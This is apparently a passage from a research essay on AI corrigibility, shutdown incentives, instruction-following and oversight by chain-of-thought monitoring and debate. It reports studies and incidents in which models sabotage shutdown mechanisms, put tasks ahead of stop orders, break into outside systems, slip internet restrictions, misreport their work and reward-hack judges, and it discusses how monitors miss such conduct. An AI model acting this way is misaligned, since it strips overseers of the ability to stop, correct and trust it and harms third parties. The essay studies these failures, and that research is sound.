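An ordinary goal gives a system reasons to violate this definition, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse and receives a utility of 10 if it finishes the day's orders and 0 if its operators switch it off first, which they do with probability 0.2. It can disable the switch, but the work reduces its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables the switch. A system that maximises expected utility therefore disables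 the switch, and would do so whenever the work reduced its utility by less than 2.

The operators could try to compensate the system by giving it a utility of *c* for shutting down when they press the switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 8 + 0.2*c*, so the system still disables it if *c* is below 5. If *c* is above 10, the system would rather be off than finish the orders, so it has reason to make the operators press the switch. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might do harm on purpose to get people to shut it down.

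When *c* is between 5 and 10, the system doesn't gain from either kind of interference, but this safe range shrinks as it finds easier ways to interfere. If disabling the switch loses it only 0.1, *c* has to be at least 9.5. The right value also depends on what the system expects to gain by continuing, so a value that suited a day's orders worth 10 is too small when a customer doubles the order.

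The utility indifference method adjusts the utility of every action so that the system's expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown switch. Soares and colleagues prove that the system then behaves as if nobody will ever press it. The system has no incentive to disable the switch, but it also has no incentive to keep the switch working. For example, if it writes software for construction machines, it will not delay the work even slightly to make the machines stop on command.

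The method can also give a system an incentive to press its own switch. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the system would expect 10 without a press, and the method would give it the same 10 after a press. The system therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected total from 5 to 10.

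Soares and colleagues found no way to combine a goal with a shutdown rule that met all their requirements. They also rejected the simpler idea of penalising deception, because a system that still gains from misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Another idea is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that a shutdown command gives it useful information. But Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error in the system's model of human values can remove its reason to obey.

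### Christiano's basin

Christiano's 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*, proposes a system that instead obeys because it acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the system itself. In the warehouse, the system would finish the orders only because its operators want it to. When they press the switch, they want it to stop, so it stops without anyone having to calculate a compensating reward.

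Christiano argues that corrigibility needs only a rough model of people. A system doesn't have to know much about human values to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts such a system with one that obeys only because it believes obedience serves long-term values it shares with its overseer. If their values differ slightly, the two become adversaries.

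Christiano also claims that a sufficiently corrigible system tends to become more corrigible. Even a system that understands its overseer's wishes poorly can know that she wants it to understand them better, so it helps her correct its understanding and passes this disposition on to the systems it builds. He compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path, and calls the range of acceptable starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

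For example, suppose a system starts with 10 units of error and each new version adds 1. If people can remove half of the existing error before each new version, the total falls to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and settles at 2. If the system protects its goals, people can't remove any error, and the total reaches 20 after ten versions. In the first case, the starting error hardly matters as long as it is small enough for the system to accept correction.

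Corrigibility affects the value of the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly because it lowers how accurate an AI's concepts need to be. A system that optimises the future for human values needs a concept of them that stays accurate for every plan, because nobody can undo its mistakes. A corrigible system can start with a mediocre concept of almost everything, because people can correct it. A weak version of the hypothesis, in which human and AI concepts match in ordinary situations but not in strange ones, could therefore be enough for corrigibility but useless for values.

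The concept of correction still has to be adequate. Like the imperfect concept of deception described earlier, it can have gaps that do little harm unless the system also has a strong goal that the overseers are obstructing, which gives the system a reason to look for the gaps.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes in *CAST* (Harms, 2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", that developers train a system with corrigibility as its only goal. He describes corrigibility as a fairly simple, universal concept that explains why a good assistant is obedient, cautious, open about what it does and willing to let people switch it off or change it. He says people can learn to recognise it fairly easily, so AI systems should be able to imitate it with existing methods, at least in familiar settings.

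The system would pursue other aims only when its operators asked it to. If they wanted orders finished, it would finish them to serve the operators, not because it valued finished orders. This matters because, as the warehouse calculation shows, a large enough order can make disabling the switch worthwhile for a system that values both corrigibility and finished orders. Disabling the switch is always a loss for a system that values only the operators' ability to correct it, whatever the order is worth.

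Like Christiano, Harms expects an almost corrigible system to help people correct it, but he doesn't think corrigibility will appear by itself in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In 2024 he left open whether the pull towards corrigibility would be stronger than the pressures against it.

Harms also proposed a formula meant to reward a system for making a person's requests matter, but in November 2025 he reported that it fails catastrophically. Roughly, the formula draws a second set of preferences at random and measures how much better the outcome would be, judged by those preferences, if the person made requests based on them instead of on what the person really wants.

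For example, suppose a woman is equally likely to want a wall painted red or blue, and the formula independently draws red or blue. Painting the wall the drawn colour counts as 1, and painting it the other colour counts as 0. A system that paints whatever colour she requests scores 1 when the drawn colour differs from the one she wants and 0 when they match, or 0.5 on average. A second system knows which colour she wants. It obeys if she asks for the other colour, but if she asks for the one she wants, it destroys the wall, which counts as −10 whichever colour was drawn. This system scores 1 − (−10) = 11 when the colours differ and 0 when they match, or 5.5 on average. It therefore scores much higher than the first system, but since people usually ask for what they want, it would nearly always destroy the wall.

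The other corrections concern the basin. A system that behaves almost corrigibly might still need a completely different design to become fully corrigible, so a series of small changes to its parameters or design may not get it there. Harms also expects the signs of trouble to disappear before the trouble does. A mechanic who stops an engine from making a worrying noise can drive the car to check whether she has fixed the fault, but developers can't safely run that kind of test on a system that might take over.

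In the arithmetic above, this lowers the share of the error that people remove. Suppose that pressure against corrigibility multiplies the remaining error by 1.5 between versions. If people remove half the error each time, the total settles at 4. If they notice and remove only a quarter, it grows by at least 12.5% with every version. The basin therefore depends on the overseers as well as the system, and the overseers need a good theory of how minds work to keep finding errors. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values.

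### Having the concept and staying corrigible

Researchers at MIRI often call corrigibility "anti-natural", and people who discuss Harms's proposal use the word in two senses. Some mean that corrigibility conflicts with drives that almost any goal produces, such as the warehouse system's drive to disable its switch. This conflict affects whether a capable system stays corrigible. Others mean that even the simplest mathematical description of corrigibility is rather complicated, which affects whether the system has the concept at all.

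Lacking the concept of corrigibility and having goals that conflict with it are separate problems. A person can understand exactly what a vow of obedience demands and break it once keeping it means giving up too much. A pocket calculator switches off every time its button is pressed, with no concept of being switched off. The natural abstraction hypothesis is directly about having the concept, so even a complete proof would not resolve the conflict with other goals.

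Yudkowsky's objection that corrigibility is a heavily reflective concept is about whether a system has the concept. It applies to some parts of the definition by Soares and colleagues more than to others. It applies less to the requirement that a shutdown button work, which is a fact about the button, and more to the requirement that the system not deceive anyone, since deception depends partly on what the system believes. Manipulation is harder still to define, because advice can also change a person's decision, and people tell the two apart mainly by which kinds of influence they would resent if they understood them.

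However, a system needs to know a good deal about people to manipulate them. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggests that an AI system that doesn't know what people find easy to understand might be bad at persuading a guard to release it, because its arguments could be too complex to follow. Christiano similarly says that judging whether somebody is being misled is easier than devising a deceptive plan, and he rejects Yudkowsky's suggestion that this only seems easy to humans. If he is right, the systems most capable of manipulation can also recognise it, though they might still not care about it.

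Harms's failed formula is some evidence on the other side. He had thought about the concept at length, and he says none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice that the formula rewarded ruin, though few checked the mathematics closely. But a concept can be easy to learn and hard to write down, as when people recognise apples without being able to define them. In 2017 Christiano gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

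Whether a system stays corrigible is harder to judge from theory. Yudkowsky argues that people should not rely on corrigibility a system has merely learned, unless the idea is simple enough for them to formalise and check. A system could seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then apply the same principle in an extreme way once it is smarter. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it looks up and reinterprets.

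One critic of the basin claim imagines a system that helps its supervisor but grows fond of somebody else, and decides to make an exception if the supervisor ever tries to hurt her. The system thinks the exception is harmless because it will probably never apply, so it sees no error to report. The critic admits that the story is made up and the machine in it very human, but adds that the argument for the basin seems to rest on a similar story. That is a fair point, and Christiano himself calls his argument informal and says that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against a failure of the learning.

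### A concept that might survive in an alien mind

Wentworth lists hopes that fail without shared concepts, but he makes an exception for corrigibility in case it is natural enough to translate even into a very alien system's terms. It could be if the concept consists mostly of general parts, such as an agent, a goal, and a change to that goal. Any mind that builds helpers might need these ideas to correct those that go wrong.

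A sceptic has called this reasoning circular. If corrigibility were not a natural idea, alien minds would control their helpers without it, for example by giving them the right goals from the start. The reasoning does seem to assume that building a helper with exactly the right goals is as hard for such minds as it is for us.

If corrigibility is simple to describe even in an alien system's internal language, people would lose much less from the natural abstraction hypothesis being false. Suppose that describing "human welfare" in that language takes eight million bits and describing corrigibility takes 500. Teaching the system human welfare would then take about 16,000 times as many fully informative labels as teaching it corrigibility. People could teach it corrigibility first, then use the corrigible system to help translate human welfare and other human concepts into its language.

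Corrigibility is a relation between a system and particular people, so a system with alien concepts also needs a way to refer to those people. A short description such as "whatever can change my goals" might pick out the engineers, anyone who has seized the building, or the computer that sends the commands. Harms warns that even if the concept of corrigibility is perfectly shared, a corrigible system remains very open to misuse, because it obeys whoever it is corrigible to.

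### Do today's models let people stop them?

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The 2026 version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that some models did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to interfere.

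The rate depended on the prompt's wording, including how clearly it told the models to allow shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind concluded that the models were responding to ambiguous instructions, not trying to preserve themselves, according to BlueDot, which hosted a small project to replicate the experiment. If so, the models weighed two instructions badly, which is much less worrying than a drive to survive. It would still be a failure of corrigibility, because an overseer who needs to stop a system may not have time to word the command perfectly.

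Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each one at some point, inserted a request to stop, and let a model respond. They used 50 programming tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from real developers' conversations with AI agents. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each task or session, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

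The models refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Taking the signature away changed the picture:

| Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
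|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The fake requests, again unsigned, were hidden in files that the models read during a task. Broadly, the models that stopped most readily for their operator also stopped most readily for a stranger. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing whom to obey, which a signature mostly solves. This is encouraging for the alien case too, because a model can check a signature without sharing our concept of a human. But a signature only shows that the sender holds the key, which may have been stolen.

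These results suggest that current models represent the idea of an authorised request to stop well enough to act on it nearly every time. They provide less evidence about whether models stay corrigible, but some of the failures resemble the warehouse system on a small scale. Among the responses that did not comply, 12% on SWE-bench and about a quarter in the developers' conversations put the task first. When a warning that its budget was nearly gone included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Not all of these were resistance, since in 18.5% of the explained failures there the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

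The test also leaves out manipulation, the behaviour that worried Soares and colleagues most. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The models' only known goals were their assigned tasks, so the test can't show what a model would do for a goal it had picked up in training. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developers' conversations, compared with 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

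Some researchers try to train systems to be indifferent to shutdown without teaching them the full concept of corrigibility. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), training rewards agents for choosing at random between the best short run and the best long run, with the aim that they have no preference about how long they run. The warehouse agent would then compare only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and among those, disabling the switch loses 1 and gains nothing. In tests unlike their training, the agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they would shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that gives a system no reason to resist changes to that goal, and reports tests in small simulated worlds and, through prompts, on language models. Such methods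 depend much less on the natural abstraction hypothesis than Harms's proposal does. They address whether a system stays open to correction, but so far only in simple settings, and a system trained not to resist shutdown might still deceive its overseers.

Harms's own proposal had almost no experimental support when he discussed it in an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. Nobody had built a benchmark for it or trained a model with corrigibility as its only goal. He has estimated that someone with a suitable dataset could train an existing open model this way in a weekend, for less than a couple of thousand dollars. Building the dataset would be harder. It would have to include cases where a helpful system and a corrigible one act differently.

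## The user's intent as a target

Harms proposes that developers train for a new target. They already train their models to follow instructions, and the alignment researcher Seth Herd expects this to remain the main target for the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he says Harms's target is probably better but doubts that developers will adopt it.

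This approach aims a system at what its user means and leaves it to people to decide what is good for them. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the standard definition: a system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries her hardest to do what H wants. If H asks for a table at "the Italian place" and she books the wrong restaurant, she has misunderstood H but is still trying to do what H wants. A system can likewise be wrong about H's wishes and still count as aligned, provided it has the concept of H's wishes and acts on it.

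In a reply to the 2025 forum post *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd agreed that it makes little sense to aim a system at a person's long-term intentions, because people have few of them. He uses "intent" more narrowly, to mean following a person's instructions as she intended them, and calls his version "do what I mean and check". In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argues that this approach avoids the need to specify human values precisely and lets the user work with the system to keep it aligned.

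### Why intent may be easier to express than values

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values". He gives no argument for this and expects researchers to find out by experiment.

One possible reason is description length. In the earlier illustration, specifying how people weigh the things they value took far more bits than pointing to a single variable. If a model already has a variable for what a speaker is trying to get done, developers only have to point to it. The user then supplies the weights a few at a time, when they matter to an instruction. The owner of the oak can say that the tree matters more to her than the light in her kitchen, and nobody has to work out how much she values light in general.

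Human mimicry means doing what a person would do in the same situation. Records of human behaviour show directly what people did, so they fit this target closely as training data. But mimicry is little help with plans too complicated for any person to have made.

A model that learned from text probably has a variable for what speakers mean. Suppose a manager emails a colleague, "Delete the old files," and later writes, "No, I meant the drafts." To predict the second email, a model has to keep track of what the manager meant, separately from what she wrote and how the colleague understood it. People's writing is full of such corrections. It also contains many failed attempts to explain what somebody wants. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that a system can predict these much more easily if it has a clear idea of what the person is struggling to say.

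Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answered that using language doesn't force a mind to think in human meanings. Exam-help services often advise students to guess which answer the graders will mark as correct instead of taking the question literally. A system that modelled the grader as a physical object might do even better without considering what the question means. Similarly, a system could learn to predict which results its user will rate highly, like a reporter that predicts human belief. Written corrections only partly address this, because people correct only the misunderstandings they notice.

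### When nobody is there to object

Someone else in that thread proposed telling such a system to optimise a company "in a way that we would accept, after a ton of deliberation". Wentworth replied that the system would represent this goal in its own concepts, and that in unfamiliar situations its idea of "company" or "accept" could be very different from ours. According to the commenter in the quantum fields thread who described the philosopher leaving the room, the difference might stay hidden because feedback corrects the system only while a person is there to accept or refuse. Once the person leaves, "would accept" refers to an event that never happens, and the system has to use its own concepts to judge what we would accept.

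Suppose Maria, who owns a chain of bakeries, tells an agent to cut her supply costs without doing anything she would object to. For three months she answers each of its 2,000 proposals within an hour. The developers train the agent on 1,600 of her answers and test it on the other 400, and it predicts all 400 correctly. But the agent's closest concept to "Maria objects" is "a refusal reaches the purchasing system", and so far the two have always coincided.

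Then Maria goes on leave for two weeks. A mill offers cheaper flour that contains soya, which the labels on her bread don't mention. Maria would object at once. The agent predicts that no refusal will reach the purchasing system, and it buys the flour. No refusal arrives, so the prediction was accurate and the agent's record shows no error.

Developers could rule out this mistake because they can understand it. The commenter was imagining a system that models the world in quantum fields. Its substitute for Maria's objection might be something nobody would think to rule out.

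The sceptic in the thread thought that somebody could always be present, and that this might not even be necessary. The commenter doubted that people would check everything a widely used chatbot writes before it reaches users. Random checks would be a compromise. If the agent makes 200 purchases while Maria is away and she would object to one in ten of them, reviewing ten at random gives her about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad purchase. An agent that learns from such reviews also has to predict what Maria would say about each purchase, since she may review any of them. But this works only for purchases she can judge, and it protects her only if she can still undo the damage.

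The sceptic also pointed out that developers test models on data held back from training, which should expose a bad concept. The commenter answered that this data usually comes from the same source as the training data. Maria's 400 answers could not expose the agent's mistake, because she gave them all at her desk, and nobody has the answers she would have given on leave.

The sceptic's best point was that the problem isn't specific to alien concepts. A system with ordinary concepts, such as "a refusal reaches the purchasing system", can also learn to track something that stops matching the user's intent when conditions change. The commenter replied that human concepts are not the most accurate ones for predicting the world, so a powerful enough system would move to better ones and could then generalise in ways that people don't expect. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the system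 is likely to have "what Maria wants" among its concepts and can learn to predict that, but it might still learn to predict the purchasing system instead.

The objection is weaker for today's language models, because they learned what people object to from text, before any user gave them feedback. Novels, letters and court records describe many people who were furious about what somebody had done while they were away. A model that can predict those reactions has evidence about what absent people would have said, but only for the kinds of acts that people eventually discover.

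### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

One commenter compared people dealing with a more advanced mind to a five-year-old, who may not understand an adult's precise definition of "heavy" but can still ask for a heavy thing. Another agreed that this could work for a while, but replied that the adult's understanding of the request isn't enough if the adult is malicious. A system could likewise know what its user authorised without that knowledge affecting its choices.

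Several events in 2026 bear on this distinction. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's bar for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. First, it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Second, it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

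"Do what I mean and check" depends on the user being able to correct misunderstandings. She can't correct one before the system acts if the system doesn't ask, or afterwards if its report is false.

It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model misunderstood what users had authorised, or understood and went ahead anyway. OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. One clue is that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction".

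Training an agent against laziness could reward it for getting past both missing files and missing permissions. An agent with a poor grasp of the user's intent will sometimes overstep by mistake because it confuses the two. But an agent that understands the user's intent perfectly can overstep too. Suppose raters give it 1 point for a finished task and take off 5 if they notice that it exceeded its permission. If they notice with probability *q*, overstepping earns 1 − 5*q* on average, and stopping earns nothing. Overstepping therefore earns more than stopping on average whenever raters notice fewer than one case in five. Understanding the user better would not change this, except by helping the agent predict which cases the raters will notice.

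Other incidents are harder to explain as misunderstandings. During the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites, Mint reports. An experimental model also accessed an Australian health system database, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Language models can explain that getting into a stranger's systems requires permission, so these agents probably had the concept of permission.

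An incident in September is more ambiguous. An agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models. The agent may not have recognised that it had crossed a limit. The shutdown experiments described earlier give clearer evidence, because in the developers' conversations most noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

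Developers could test whether the model lacks the concept of authorisation by showing a fresh copy a record of what the agent did and asking which steps the user had authorised. If the copy correctly identifies the steps where the agent overstepped, the model has the concept, and the fault lies in what controls its actions. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky treats this kind of fault as a separate worry from alien concepts, and the break-ins fit that worry better.

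Herd's explanation would be that instruction following competes with other goals. He counts roughly four objectives in current training: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. He worries most about the last, because it strongly rewards correct answers, whether or not they serve people's interests. He also expects future systems to have memory. Such a system could reason about how its goals fit together and remember its conclusions, so its behaviour might change after training. Holding back a release would not be enough protection, since many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

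### Which version the target needs

Targeting the user's intent doesn't require the strongest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which human values are a shared concept. While the user is watching, the system only needs to be able to learn her concepts from a few examples, because she can correct whatever it gets wrong. Herd similarly argues that following instructions tolerates more error than pursuing values, since the user can explain herself and the system can ask questions. If the system works alone for weeks, its concept of what she means has to stay accurate in cases she will never check, so it needs nearly the same robust approximation as a retargeted search. If human concepts have no faithful translation, instructions work only as long as somebody checks the results.

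Sometimes the user has no definite intention for the system to share. One commenter argues that a thermostat's behaviour doesn't settle whether it wants the right temperature at its sensor, in the room or in the whole world, and thinks a superintelligent system would face the same problem when interpreting us. Maria may have no view on frozen dough until somebody asks her, and her answer may depend on how the agent phrases the question. Even if the agent shared her concepts perfectly, it could not tell what she intended before she had formed a view.

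People also give bad instructions that they fully mean. If Maria asks to cancel her food-safety inspections because she wrongly believes she is paying for them twice, an agent that understands her perfectly will cancel them. Herd suggests having the system predict the consequences of major requests before carrying them out, which helps only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

Herd also lists questions about whose intent counts. Members of a group may give a system conflicting orders, or its user may die or be impersonated. Training that emphasizes following instructions could also make a system more likely to obey strangers who know how to bypass its refusals. And if a system's highest goal is to follow its latest instruction, it has a reason to resist the next one, including an order to shut down. To prevent this, Herd proposes a ranked list of standing orders with shutdown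 at the top, though he admits it feels like a clumsy hack.

A malicious user is the hardest case, because the target is whatever that person wants. Developers therefore also train models to refuse harmful requests. One commenter on Herd's essay compares this to a reflex and argues that it can't cover the growing number of ways a request might hurt someone. The commenter thinks the system will have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. In the commenter's view, language models already understand those values quite well but apply them inconsistently and give way to special pleading. If that is right, developers who target intent to avoid specifying human values will still need the system to apply those values to protect everyone except the user. Better shared concepts would also make an obedient system more useful to a malicious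 user, since it would misunderstand fewer of their instructions.

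## Plans that assume shared concepts without saying so

Wentworth's list of what people would lose if AI systems thought in alien concepts omits several plans that researchers now work on. These plans describe procedures, such as reading a model's reasoning or staging a debate, so it is easy to overlook that a person and a machine must share a concept at some step.

### Reading a model's reasoning

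Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have a second model, the monitor, read this text for signs of trouble. This plan assumes that the words in the reasoning mean the same to the model as to whoever reads them. It can work if different minds use concepts from the same limited set, because a model that learned English from people then probably shares many of their concepts.

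*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for the plan. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match what the model actually computes. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in the text, and the text must tell the monitor more than the model's actions do. The first three conditions can hold even when the model and the monitor have different concepts. Suppose Maria's purchasing agent writes, "Maria doesn't object to this purchase," and means only that no refusal reached the purchasing system. The sentence is readable and gives the agent's real reason, but a monitor that reads it in the ordinary sense will let the purchase through.

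Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate a limit on how much misunderstanding can cost. They split a monitor's error in two. The information gap, ε₁, measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after reading its reasoning. The elicitation error, ε₂, measures how badly the monitor judges whether that behaviour is the kind people are looking for, such as cheating on a test. Compared with an ideal monitor, its accuracy falls by at most

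√(2(ε₁ + ε₂)),

with both errors in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If each error is only 0.01, the limit is already 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Alien concepts would increase ε₁. Developers could reduce it to zero by using a copy of the model as the monitor, since a copy has all the same concepts. But the copy would still have to know what people mean by cheating, and be willing to report it. Anwar and colleagues expect ε₂ to be the larger error in current models.

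Developers also need a way to measure whether reasoning is readable. Davies and Bearman propose that a language model score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after developers calibrate the scores against human ratings. "Easy to follow" is almost exactly the concept Yudkowsky suspected an AI system might lack. If the scores match human ratings well, that supports Wentworth's guess that any mind that predicts people will acquire the concept, at least for the kinds of reasoning people have rated. The rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model being evaluated needed.

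Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions, then gave two small models longer and longer portions and had them finish the task. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a fairly accurate model can still produce reasoning that weaker models can use. These results probably have more to do with skipped steps than with alien concepts, but either can make reasoning hard for a weaker reader to follow.

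Recent leading models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need methods beyond reading it. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be misbehaviour it missed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is also harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible.

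Future designs may move more of the reasoning out of words. According to news reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read the reasoning. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found in its tests that DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time, was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma model. This may be partly because it still works through the blocks in order.

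If a model's concepts only partly match human ones, a monitor such as the Jacobian lens is most useful as an alarm, because a warning is more informative than the absence of one.

### Debate before a human judge

Unlike a monitor, the judge in a debate has help understanding the model, because a second system has a reason to explain it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the original proposal, suggests training two systems by rewarding whichever one convinces a human judge, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The plan assumes that debaters can defend true answers step by step in terms the judge understands. The judge doesn't have to share the systems' concepts at the start, but must be able to learn them from a reasonable amount of explanation.

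If nobody can explain a concept to the judge, a true answer that depends on it will lose to a false answer with a familiar argument, and training will push debaters towards familiar arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They note that some truths may be knowable only through intuition built from many examples, such as a researcher's taste in experiments.

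Buhl and colleagues worry more about words that change meaning. In the debates they describe, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones, and people judge only the smallest. Suppose a debater argues that a new coating is suitable for baby bottles because the coating is safe and anything safe is suitable for baby bottles. In the first claim "safe" means that the coating doesn't burn, and in the second it means that it harms nobody. A judge who sees one claim at a time will accept both. Their example protocol doesn't include cross-examination, which would expose the switch.

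Ambiguity already causes errors in simpler debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which the strongest AI judge chose the wrong answer. Six of the 12 errors in debates about common misconceptions came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. Eleven of the 12 errors in debates about logic puzzles came from the judge's own bad logic. Ambiguity is therefore a large part of the problem in ordinary language, but not where the terms are exact.

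Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten topics that few of them knew, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Before the debate, 41.3% of judges picked the correct one of two statements. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 57.6% did. The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would get 50%. When a single adviser argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

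In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. On programming problems and grid puzzles, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 points for three of five model pairs and had no effect for the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. A judge can check the claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input. But if the criticism used a concept the judge lacked, the judge could only trust it or ignore it.

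Debate can also improve training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. With rewards from the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and lasted much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Without a length limit, though, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing more. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but would leave little room to teach a judge an unfamiliar concept.

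### Weak supervisors and strong students

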